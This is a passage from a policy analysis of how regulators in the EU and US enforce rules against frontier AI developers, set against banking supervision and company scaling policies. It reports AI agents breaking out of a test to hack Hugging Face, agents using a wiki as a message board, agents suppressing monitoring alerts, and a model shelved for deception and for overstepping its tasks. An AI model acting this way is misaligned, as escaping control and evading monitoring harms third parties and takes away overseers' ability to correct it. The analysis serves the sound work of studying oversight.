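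The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. As a lawyer who represents providers, he is well placed to know. Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, confirmed the requests in an interview on 26 August. Some reports give 1 September, but that was the day of a press briefing where the Commission discussed them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026).

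The number of companies asked about safety is also unclear. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which reports the interview with Virkkunen, gives that number for the questions about copyright. Virkkunen said only that "some" developers of the most advanced models had received questions about safety, which covered protection against theft of the model, access for outside evaluators and monitoring of how people use a model after its release.

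The requests about copyright went to companies that had not published the training-data summary or had ignored informal questions. This was a modest escalation, since the companies now had a legal duty to answer. According to Euractiv, if they still do not answer, the Commission can send another request and then fine them, though Article 101 does not require the second request.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had got into the systems of three organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext, officials said at the time that both companies had told the Commission before the public knew, and one official left open whether a formal follow-up would be necessary.

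In September the Commission would not say whether either company had received a formal request. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters on 11 September that the Act was "fully enforced" and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen notes that he also declined to say when OpenAI had reported a separate incident, in which its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and outsiders cannot judge the delay without knowing that date.

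By mid-October the Commission had sent both companies requests for information because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. In November it sent further questions about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

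By late November 2026 the Commission had not announced a formal evaluation under Article 92, a corrective measure or a fine against any provider of a general-purpose model.

### Forbearance or a slow start

Some of this looks like the early stages of forbearance. Four months after two serious incidents, the Commission was still asking questions. The first requests went mainly to companies that were not already talking to the AI Office, so a company in dialogue could expect gentler treatment, even if its model was more dangerous. American bank examiners in the 1980s were also too lenient with cooperative managers.

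But four months is a short time, and the breaches that American regulators tolerated in GAO's 1991 study had lasted far longer on average. An information request is also the natural first step under the Act, and the AI Office followed up with OpenAI and Anthropic when their answers left gaps.

The Commission's legal position is uncertain as well. Experts disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents, according to Bot Mutiny. The agents escaped during testing, and a power to withdraw or recall a model helps little if the developer has not released it. A regulator that expects a court challenge has good reason to collect evidence first, especially in the case that will set the precedent.

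The AI Office is also small. In July the unit that evaluates models had 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Virkkunen puts the whole office at more than 140 people, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Commission announced 38 more on 31 July (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

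The Omnibus gave the AI Office more work by making it responsible for many AI systems as well as models. The law provides for "adequate resources", but subject to the EU's normal budget procedure, so the money is not guaranteed. It also lets the office recover its costs from companies that break the rules on AI systems. That would ease the kind of money shortage that held back the thrift regulators, but the office has to find a breach before it can bill a company, and the Omnibus did not extend cost recovery to models.

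American pressure is the least innocent explanation. McNeil reports that large EU antitrust fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump, and most of the leading AI developers are American. In December 2025, after the Commission fined the social network X, the US government threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions. It also barred Thierry Breton, the commissioner who had opened the case, from entering the United States.

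The Commission also wants US support for a global agreement on AI and hopes that Trump's losses in the November 2026 midterm elections will make one easier to reach, according to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. A heavy fine on OpenAI would not help those talks.

So the Commission has a motive to wait, as the thrift regulators did, but its conduct so far is just as consistent with the caution of a new office. The leniency that survived in American banking was hard to detect for the same reason. Outsiders can't check whether the Commission has missed a step, because the AI Act sets no deadlines for it to act. An escalation rule would at least make that check possible.

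### The Digital Omnibus

Lawmakers moved some of the dates that the Act did set. The rules for high-risk AI systems in sensitive uses, such as screening job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect six days earlier, on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028.

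The official reasons are that the technical standards telling companies how to comply were late, and that many of the national authorities meant to supervise those companies were not in place on time. Punishing companies for failing to meet standards that did not yet exist would have been unfair, and EU institutions and national governments had caused much of the delay.

The legislature changed the law openly, so this was not forbearance in the strict sense, where a regulator quietly ignores the law. The Omnibus did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models, and it tightened the Act in places. It banned systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, and it let the AI Office inspect companies' premises when supervising AI systems.

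Still, companies now know that lawmakers will postpone a deadline in the AI Act if enough of the preparation runs late. European governments similarly relaxed the deficit rules in 2005. An escalation rule can require a regulator to act, but the legislature that wrote the rule can always change it.

### The case against X

The AI Act is too new to show what the Commission does when dialogue fails. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is a better guide because the Commission also enforces it against American companies and can also choose whether to fine them.

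The Commission opened formal proceedings against the social network X in December 2023. In July 2024 it sent X preliminary findings that users could buy the blue checkmark that had once meant a verified identity, that X's public archive of advertisements was inadequate, and that researchers could not get the data the law entitled them to. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for those three breaches. It had not yet decided the more contentious part of the case, about illegal content and manipulation.

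The process took almost two years, including 17 months after the Commission had told X what it thought was wrong. X had a right to see the evidence and respond, and commitments from the company could have ended the case at any point. But the breaches were simple, since anyone could see who was buying checkmarks. An evaluation of an AI model's dangers will involve far more disputed facts.

At the same pace, a case against an AI developer that began in December 2026 would end in a fine in late 2028. The developer would probably have replaced the model several times by then. Neither the Digital Services Act nor the AI Act's articles on general-purpose models set a deadline for closing a case.

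The Commission fined X even though senior American officials had criticised the case before the decision. One fine is weak evidence, and nobody outside the Commission knows whether politics delayed or reduced it, but it suggests that the Commission is willing to punish a powerful American company. The timing is less encouraging, because a developer that expects to wait two years for a penalty may not be much deterred.

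### The argument for cooperation

The Commission's page *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with providers as "a first tool of choice" for assessing compliance and answering their questions. The AI Office had held such dialogues for a year before its powers began, and the Commission writes that in this respect "nothing changes in August". It may use its enforcement powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

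There is a good case for this. Nobody has decades of failure data on AI models, as engineers have on pumps and valves, and the companies know far more about their models than the regulator does. If the office fined every early mistake, companies would soon report fewer of them. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the summer's incidents before they became public, and they might not have done so if reporting led automatically to a penalty. The Act also requires fines to be proportionate, and a company that is working out how to meet a new and vague duty is in a different position from one that refuses to meet it.

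The cooperative year also had weaknesses. The largest providers were the hesitant ones, and many published a thin summary of their training data or none at all, according to Euractiv. Some companies did not answer informal questions about copyright, so dialogue with them had already failed by August 2026.

The most direct reply came in November, in an open letter to EU leaders from the Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, three organisations that work on AI policy, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others. Uuk reports that they want the Commission to follow its information requests with "the full escalation ladder", up to fines and removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and want the EU to be able to check those claims, including how much computation a company has used.

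That second demand would matter even for the Act's automatic trigger, because the provider counts its own training operations. A provider that wants to avoid the duties for systemic risk has a reason to undercount those operations, just as failing banks had reason to overstate their capital.

The letter differs from the Commission's position mainly on when cooperation should end. Even the FDIC's mild 2023 policy set a point at which examiners had to consider enforcement. The Commission's page gives no test for when a dialogue has failed and no limit on how long one may last. A company that answers every Commission letter but changes little could therefore stay in dialogue for as long as the Commission allows.

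## OpenAI's July 2026 security incident and the US response

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them. Twelve days after the announcement, the European Commission gained the power to fine OpenAI, but it was not required to do so. American officials could also respond in many ways, but the law required them to do almost nothing.

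### State reporting laws

The most relevant law in force was California's SB 53, the first in the country to regulate developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models, according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*. Since January 2026 it has covered companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. These companies must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a public safety agency within 24 hours.

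The law requires the office to review each report but not to act on it. California's attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation if it fails to report an incident or breaks its own published safety framework. The attorney general can also decline to sue without giving a reason.

OpenAI may not have had to report the break-in. Under SB 53, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute whether the July events fit that description. The law also keeps the reports confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check whether a company has filed one.

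New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late for this incident. It gives large developers 72 hours to report an incident and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services, which shared supervision of Signature Bank with the FDIC. The state's attorney general may sue for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder text before signing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state and international rules by the think tank CSIS, finds the same pattern across the states, where modest laws that mirror existing industry practice have passed and the most demanding proposals have not.

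### Required and chosen responses

| Date in 2026 | Response | Required or chosen |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI announces the break-in | Chosen |
| Within 15 days of discovery | Report to California under SB 53 | Required only if the event met the law's definition |
| 23 July | House members put forward the FRONTIER Act and a "kill switch" bill | Chosen |
| 4 August | Five senators question the administration about its oversight of new models | Chosen |
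| August | METR publishes its investigation | Chosen |
| 24 September | Senators Schatz and Warner introduce a bill for an AI safety board | Chosen |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | Chosen |

Under Executive Order 14409, the federal government had a procedure for reviewing frontier models before their release, but participation was voluntary. The senators complained in their letter that the administration had handled recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI haphazardly (Office of Sen. Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). All five senators are Democrats, so they had a political reason to complain about a Republican administration.

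Fifteen states also demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Officials chose to respond to this incident, but they may not respond to the next one if it involves a better-liked company or comes at a worse time.

### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation after the attack and sued OpenAI in San Francisco 118 days after the company's announcement. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given OpenAI's poor security practices (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its models "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public" (AFP, *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta counts the break-in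 as one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026).

Bonta argues that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance under state law and that its safety promises were deceptive. He wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). California can bring nuisance and deception claims against any kind of business, and these claims do not depend on whether the break-in met SB 53's narrow definition.

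OpenAI said that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that since July the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for spotting agents that act against its instructions. He also promised to keep working with Bonta's office.

OpenAI's complaint has some merit, since Anthropic disclosed in July that its own models had got into three organisations' systems. But the argument would excuse every company as long as enough of them had the same problem. Thrift regulators were in that position in the 1980s, when so many institutions were insolvent that enforcing the rules against all of them was unaffordable, whereas a lawsuit against a single company is at least possible.

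### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act two days after OpenAI's announcement. The bill's main parts come from a broader draft that he and Representative Lori Trahan released in June. That draft closely followed SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois bill, SB 315, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The FRONTIER Act was still before two House committees in early September, according to LegiScan's tracking page, *US HB9925* (2026).

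The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose more duties on larger developers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would have to report incidents and publish a report on each new model it releases. A company that also spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned more than $50 million over three years would need a yearly outside audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A company that spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its framework and other precautions are good enough.

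| Step | Trigger | Who acts | Can they decline? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review of an incident report | The developer reports a critical safety incident, normally within 72 hours | Under secretary of commerce for AI security | No, but nothing has to follow |
| Extra assessment by a verifier | The under secretary thinks it necessary, for example after an incident | Under secretary | Yes |
| Lawsuit for up to $1 million per violation per day | Breach of the duties on reporting, audits or verification | US attorney general, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme | Yes |
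| Referral for an emergency order | The verifier determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk | Verifier, within 72 hours | No, once it has made that determination |
| Emergency order to suspend or restrict a model | Imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of commerce | Yes |
| Lifting the order | The risk has passed, or the developer has met the order's conditions | Secretary of commerce | No |

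OpenAI might not have had to report the July break-in under SB 53's definition, but it probably would have had to under this bill's, which covers any loss of control over a frontier model, whether or not anyone is hurt.

An emergency order, by contrast, would depend on a catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A secretary could justify an order by arguing that agents capable of breaking into one company might soon do damage on that scale, or decline to issue one because they had not yet done so. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary, calls the proposal "a visibility bill at heart", though one with strong enforcement powers.

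The secretary would have to justify issuing an order but not declining to issue one. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and a statement of its basis, while a final order requires a written finding that includes the supporting facts. Congress must receive a copy of either within three days. A final order lapses after 90 days unless the secretary makes a new finding. The 1991 bank law also uses a 90-day interval, but it requires regulators to justify inaction.

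The bill makes emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk, so if the secretary were reluctant to issue one, no one else in the federal government could step in.

The verifiers' duty to refer dangerous models within 72 hours looks more like an escalation rule, but it begins only after a verifier has decided that the danger is imminent, and the verifier works for the company it would be reporting. The bill tries to counter this by directing the under secretary to write rules requiring that verifiers lose their licences in certain cases, such as when models they approved turn out to be inadequately protected. The bill's firmest penalty therefore falls on the verifiers rather than the developers.

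Developers would have less to fear from an unfavourable assessment. Within 14 days, a company must tell its verifier what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections. The verifier then gives an opinion on whether that is enough, and the company sends the opinion to the under secretary. The bill fines companies that skip these steps but does not expressly require companies to make the corrections. A developer could file every document on time, including an opinion that its response is inadequate, and still have unresolved problems, much as Silicon Valley Bank had open supervisory concerns.

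A good reason not to make suspension automatic is that an order would stop part of a company's business based on a prediction, and the methods for making such predictions are immature. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that the most important requirements in OpenAI's published blueprint for federal rules, including evaluations of severe risks and outside audits, rely on methods that do not exist yet. If every referral led to a suspension, verifiers with untested methods would in effect decide which models Americans could use. The bill also lacks a duty to answer referrals in writing, and the objection to automatic suspension is much weaker against that duty.

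The bill would also stop states from imposing new duties on developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside auditing and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed this clause at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so Bonta's nuisance claim would probably survive.

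State attorneys general could also sue under the federal law, so enforcement would depend less on one official. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait until the federal one ended. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could bring a weak case and settle it.

### The Senate bills

Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act on 24 September, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to evaluate risks and set enforceable standards. It would also require companies to share new models with the government before releasing them, according to *Schatz Pushes AI Oversight As Tech Goes Rogue* (Grube, 2026).

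Penalties would apply only to breaches of the board's standards, so none would be possible until the board had written them. Mills says non-compliance "could" lead to a penalty of up to $250,000 per violation per day, and officials would be free to ask for less. Schatz, Warner and their colleague Andy Kim tried to force a vote on the bill, but by 8 October the Senate had not even scheduled a committee vote.

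A bill that Warner sponsored in July contains something closer to a preset penalty. Developers would have to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency access at least 21 days before release. Companies that did not comply would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). A minimum fine would prevent token penalties like the zero fines the Commission proposed for Spain and Portugal, but someone would still have to bring the case.

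Another bill is more likely to pass than either of these. In September, Semafor reported that only a bill being prepared by Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune, had a chance of passing before 2027. Cruz described it as addressing catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats, but the July break-in involved neither. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also wanted a duty of care for AI companies, power for the government to block unsafe models, and an override of state AI laws.

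The House "kill switch" bill would likewise authorise the government to shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*. Congress has put far more effort into giving officials stronger powers than into making sure they use them.

### Why officials might hold back

An official who considers suspending a leading company's models has to consider the effect on the economy. The economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, helped by business investment in AI, according to Axios' *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). Anthropic alone has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is about thirteen years of revenue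 at its third-quarter pace of $17 billion per quarter. An order that stopped Anthropic from growing would also hurt its suppliers.

In 2008 the government aided the largest American banks partly because it feared their failure would hurt everyone else. The comparison with AI is limited because a bank's collapse can freeze other firms' money overnight, while suspending a model leaves its developer's other models and its competitors' models running.

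Companies of this size can also afford the proposed fines. Anthropic's revenue is about $185 million a day, so it would earn back a daily fine of $1 million in about eight minutes. Defying an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would cost up to $10 million a day, little more than an hour's revenue. The prospect of ten years in prison for anyone who wilfully violates an order is probably a better deterrent.

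The government is also a customer of the AI companies. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The companies could do without this money, which is roughly a day's revenue for Anthropic now, but agencies that have built their work around a model would find it harder to stop using it. The FRONTIER Act reduces this problem because an order can apply to some users and exempt others. The government can also, as a buyer, demand safer products, and OpenAI's blueprint includes a safety condition for federal purchases.

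Officials also worry about falling behind China. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), estimates that the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December. A provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days and a final order another 90, so the two together could outlast that lead. This is a serious argument against stopping all American developers at once, but a weaker one against suspending one model from one company, since its American rivals could continue their work.

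### Courts, liability and public opinion

Some people would leave AI oversight to courts and public pressure, and events since July partly support them. California sued a leading developer within four months without an escalation rule requiring it to. Florida had already sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over alleged deception and harm to children (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By its own account, OpenAI also improved its safeguards after the break-in, although no legal order required it to.

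This approach has advantages over a preset rule. General laws on nuisance and deception do not require legislators to predict which kind of incident will matter, and the difficulty of predicting that defeated many of the proposed triggers for banks. The country also has fifty state attorneys general, so a company cannot rely on a single regulator's patience. Most of them are elected, and voters are uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), an AP-NORC poll, found that 64 percent of American adults held that view, including majorities in both parties.

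Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it has. Suppose a developer worth 500 runs a 1 percent risk of an accident that would cost other people 2,000. The expected harm is 20, but the owners' expected loss is only 5, because they can lose at most 500. They would pay 4 for a safeguard that removed the risk but would refuse to pay 10, although paying it would leave everyone else better off. The losses of the failing bank's owners in the earlier example were capped in the same way. For accidents that cost less than the company is worth, liability gives the owners the right incentive, provided the courts hold them responsible.

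Lawsuits are also slow, and attorneys general can drop or settle them. Bonta will have to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were inadequate, which could take years unless the company settles. By then OpenAI will probably have replaced the models involved.

Courts and voters can only react to incidents they hear about. Hugging Face was an outside victim, so OpenAI could hardly have kept the break-in secret. In October, however, OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. According to Boone, Bonta's complaint cites that disclosure. Another company that finds the same problem may decide it is safer to keep quiet, unless a law clearly requires it to report.

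## Proposals for mandatory escalation against AI developers

The AI Act and the American bills give officials powers they can choose not to use. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes a scheme closer to the bank law, with measurements of a model determining which controls apply to it. He borrows mainly from Basel III, the international capital standards that followed the 2008 crisis. Basel III requires banks with riskier assets to hold more capital, and Mehta would similarly require developers with riskier models to test and restrict them more.

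The scheme applies to models that developers use internally, which are often more capable than anything on sale and which few laws cover. The first part is a reporting system in which developers, outside testers and government evaluators would tell a public coordinator about dangerous capabilities, thefts and signs of lost control. The coordinator would then alert expert groups that had prepared their responses in advance. The second part is a set of three scores that determine the controls.

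### Three scores for an AI model

Effective compute-at-risk (ECAR) estimates how much damage a model could do if it misbehaved:

ECAR = C × A × R.

C is the amount of computation used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, meaning the share of other systems and users it can affect. A and R run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most autonomous or most widely deployed system in the industry.

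Cumulative red-team hours (CRTH) counts the time that experts have spent attacking the model to find its weaknesses:

CRTH = Σ hᵢ × ιᵢ × αᵢ.

Here hᵢ is the number of hours that tester i worked, ιᵢ is a weight for the tester's independence from the developer, and αᵢ is a weight for access. αᵢ is 1.0 for full access to the model's internals, 0.7 for permission to retrain it on new examples, 0.4 for generous remote access and 0.2 for ordinary remote access.

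The alignment robustness score measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how consistently a model follows its safety rules when testers try to trick it or give it long tasks.

Mehta works through a hypothetical Model X, an agent that about 400 researchers use inside a large developer. Training took 3 × 10^26 operations. He puts its autonomy at 0.70 and its reach at 0.15, which gives an ECAR of about 3.2 × 10^25. But the developer has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so the autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and the reach as high as 0.25. The scheme uses the upper figures:

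3 × 10^26 × 0.85 × 0.25 ≈ 6.4 × 10^25.

The strictest tier starts at 5 × 10^25, and Model X falls into it because its developer withheld information. This design is clever because firms usually benefit from withholding information when regulators try to assess them.

The testing record looks better than it is.

| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
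| Hired outside team | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

A model in the strictest tier needs 1,000 weighted hours, and Model X has 588. It also scores 0.62 for robustness, below the minimum of 0.75. The developer must therefore cut the agent off from most of the network, stop it from writing to the software pipeline that feeds the developer's products, and freeze the number of users and tools. The developer must also commission an independent evaluation before anyone reconsiders the tier.

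The developer could make up the missing 412 hours with another 1,373 hours of work by its own team, 841 by the hired team, or 412 by the government institute if the institute had full access. The formula therefore gives developers a reason to grant outsiders access.

### What the scores can bear

All of Mehta's thresholds are illustrative, and he wants a pilot project to set the real ones. Part of the design would also need to change, because it scores autonomy and reach relative to the industry. If a rival built a system twice as autonomous as today's leader, Model X's autonomy score would fall by half. Its upper ECAR would drop to 3.2 × 10^25, and it would leave the strictest tier without having changed. Mehta defends relative scores because they keep attention on the leading models, but in a fast-moving field they would loosen the rule every year unless the coordinator also lowered the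 thresholds.

Mehta expects developers to game the scores, as banks did. Banks may estimate the riskiness of their own assets, and they tended to choose favourable assumptions. Basel responded with a floor that stops a bank's own estimate from falling below 72.5 percent of the standard one. Mehta proposes standard tables for autonomy and reach that would serve the same purpose, along with audits and publication of both estimates. A 72.5 percent floor would be too low here, because it would let Model X's developer report 4.6 × 10^25 instead of 6.4 × 10^25, just under the threshold.

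Mehta also names four ways the comparison with banking fails. Bank examiners have a balance sheet, in which assets must equal debts plus capital, so an examiner who finds a bad loan knows how much capital to subtract. AI capability has no such accounts. Banks also have creditors and shareholders who reprice their risk every day, while no market does this for a developer's safety. Credit cycles last for years, but AI capabilities change in weeks or quarters, which leaves supervisors less time to think. Finally, a central bank can lend to banks in a panic, but nobody has an equivalent remedy for a dangerous model that has already spread.

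He concedes that a critic could say the scheme looks rigorous but lacks the conditions that make it work. He replies that the scores are a starting point, which exercises and pilots should test and correct. That is fair, but the banking record suggests keeping expectations modest. Failed banks had audited accounts, and their assets were still worth about a quarter less than the books showed. A score based on someone's estimate of "reach" deserves less trust than audited accounts, and probably shouldn't be enough to trigger a shutdown by itself.

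The scheme is also less automatic than the example suggests. Mehta wants controls to tighten when the whole industry speeds up, and he proposes a public index of its speed. The coordinator would have to respond publicly to the index but would keep the final decision. This resembles the FDIC's 2023 escalate-or-explain policy.

A larger gap is that Mehta assumes the major developers will comply. He starts with a voluntary pilot and leaves the problem of companies that refuse for later work on export controls and monitoring of computing power. A developer that ignored the limits on Model X would face no preset consequence. His proposal sets out what a developer must do as its models become riskier, but an escalation rule also has to set out what officials must do when the developer doesn't comply.

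### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI developers have already written escalation rules of a kind for themselves. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar documents, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the research organisation GovAI. Anthropic promised to introduce specified safeguards if a model reached a specified level of capability, such as giving real help with biological weapons, and to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready in time.

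On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, partly because it was hard to tell whether the trigger had been met. Anthropic (2026) explains that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests don't show that the risk is high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models exist by the time such trials end.

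The other main reason was competition. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic earns its money from new models, so it has an interest in this argument. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but they also think the competitive problem is real.

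They had also never expected Anthropic to pause, and a company's threat to pause, like an official's threat to enforce, has no effect if nobody believes it. A footnote in an earlier version let the company lower its safeguards if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent ones.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said the old policy also created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". According to Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, he does not believe that Anthropic gave in. Bank managers under similar pressure reported capital just above 2 percent. A heavy automatic penalty works badly when the firm facing it also takes the measurement that triggers it.

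Anthropic now commits to delaying its most capable models if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures. It admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds, though it says it would consider a pause in other cases. It revised the policy four more times by July, and three of the revisions changed a capability threshold. Anthropic publicly explained each revision, and its board has to approve every change, but a trigger can hardly bind a company that can redefine it three times in five months.

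Gallagher collects other cases that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, has tracked.

| Company | Its own rule | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, 2025 | No release of a model that lies more than 50 percent of the time on a test called MASK | A week later, released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit did not apply to it |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | Safeguards against misaligned behaviour for a model with "High" ability in cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex, conceded that its safeguards might not appear to meet the standard, and called the wording ambiguous |
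| Google, February 2026 | New evaluations after a material increase in performance | Released an update that more than doubled its score on a reasoning test, pointed to the evaluation of the older model, and later mentioned further tests |

xAI's next example was a model that scored 49 percent. That may be a coincidence, but it is where one would expect a company to land if it were aiming for the limit.

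OpenAI's conduct since its agents broke into Hugging Face in July is better evidence for self-restraint. On 7 August it announced that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in its next model, Astra, and suspended internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It also stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and paused its largest planned training run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

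In the same document OpenAI describes a small escalation rule of its own. When its monitoring system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. As in the bank law's treatment of critically undercapitalized banks, the default is to act, and whoever wants to continue has to justify it. The rule depends on the alarm arriving, and in October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts.

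On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, cited high levels of deception and a tendency to go beyond the assigned task without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). People had expected the model to be a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*), so OpenAI gave up something valuable even though no law required it to.

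It is uncertain how far this example applies to other cases, because OpenAI had just had an embarrassing security incident, 15 states were demanding answers, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI also decides when to lift its restrictions. By its own account, it restarted the large training run on 28 August after introducing new safety requirements. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can reject safeguards that an internal group recommends. The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, though it must first confirm that the risk has changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

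Companies that judge themselves can also reach different conclusions in the same month. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced its pause days after Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough for it to continue. Both may have been right about their own models, but outsiders had little means of checking.

Laws such as California's SB 53 try to make these promises enforceable by letting the attorney general sue a developer that breaks its published framework. Developers have responded by writing a second document to comply with the law. Gallagher describes Anthropic's as much thinner than its scaling policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. OpenAI (2026) published its own in May, and keeps the practices that go beyond legal requirements in the Preparedness Framework. If companies can be punished for breaking promises,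 they will promise less, so a legislature that wants strict thresholds probably has to write them itself or give the job to someone other than the developers.

### Measured risk and plain breaches

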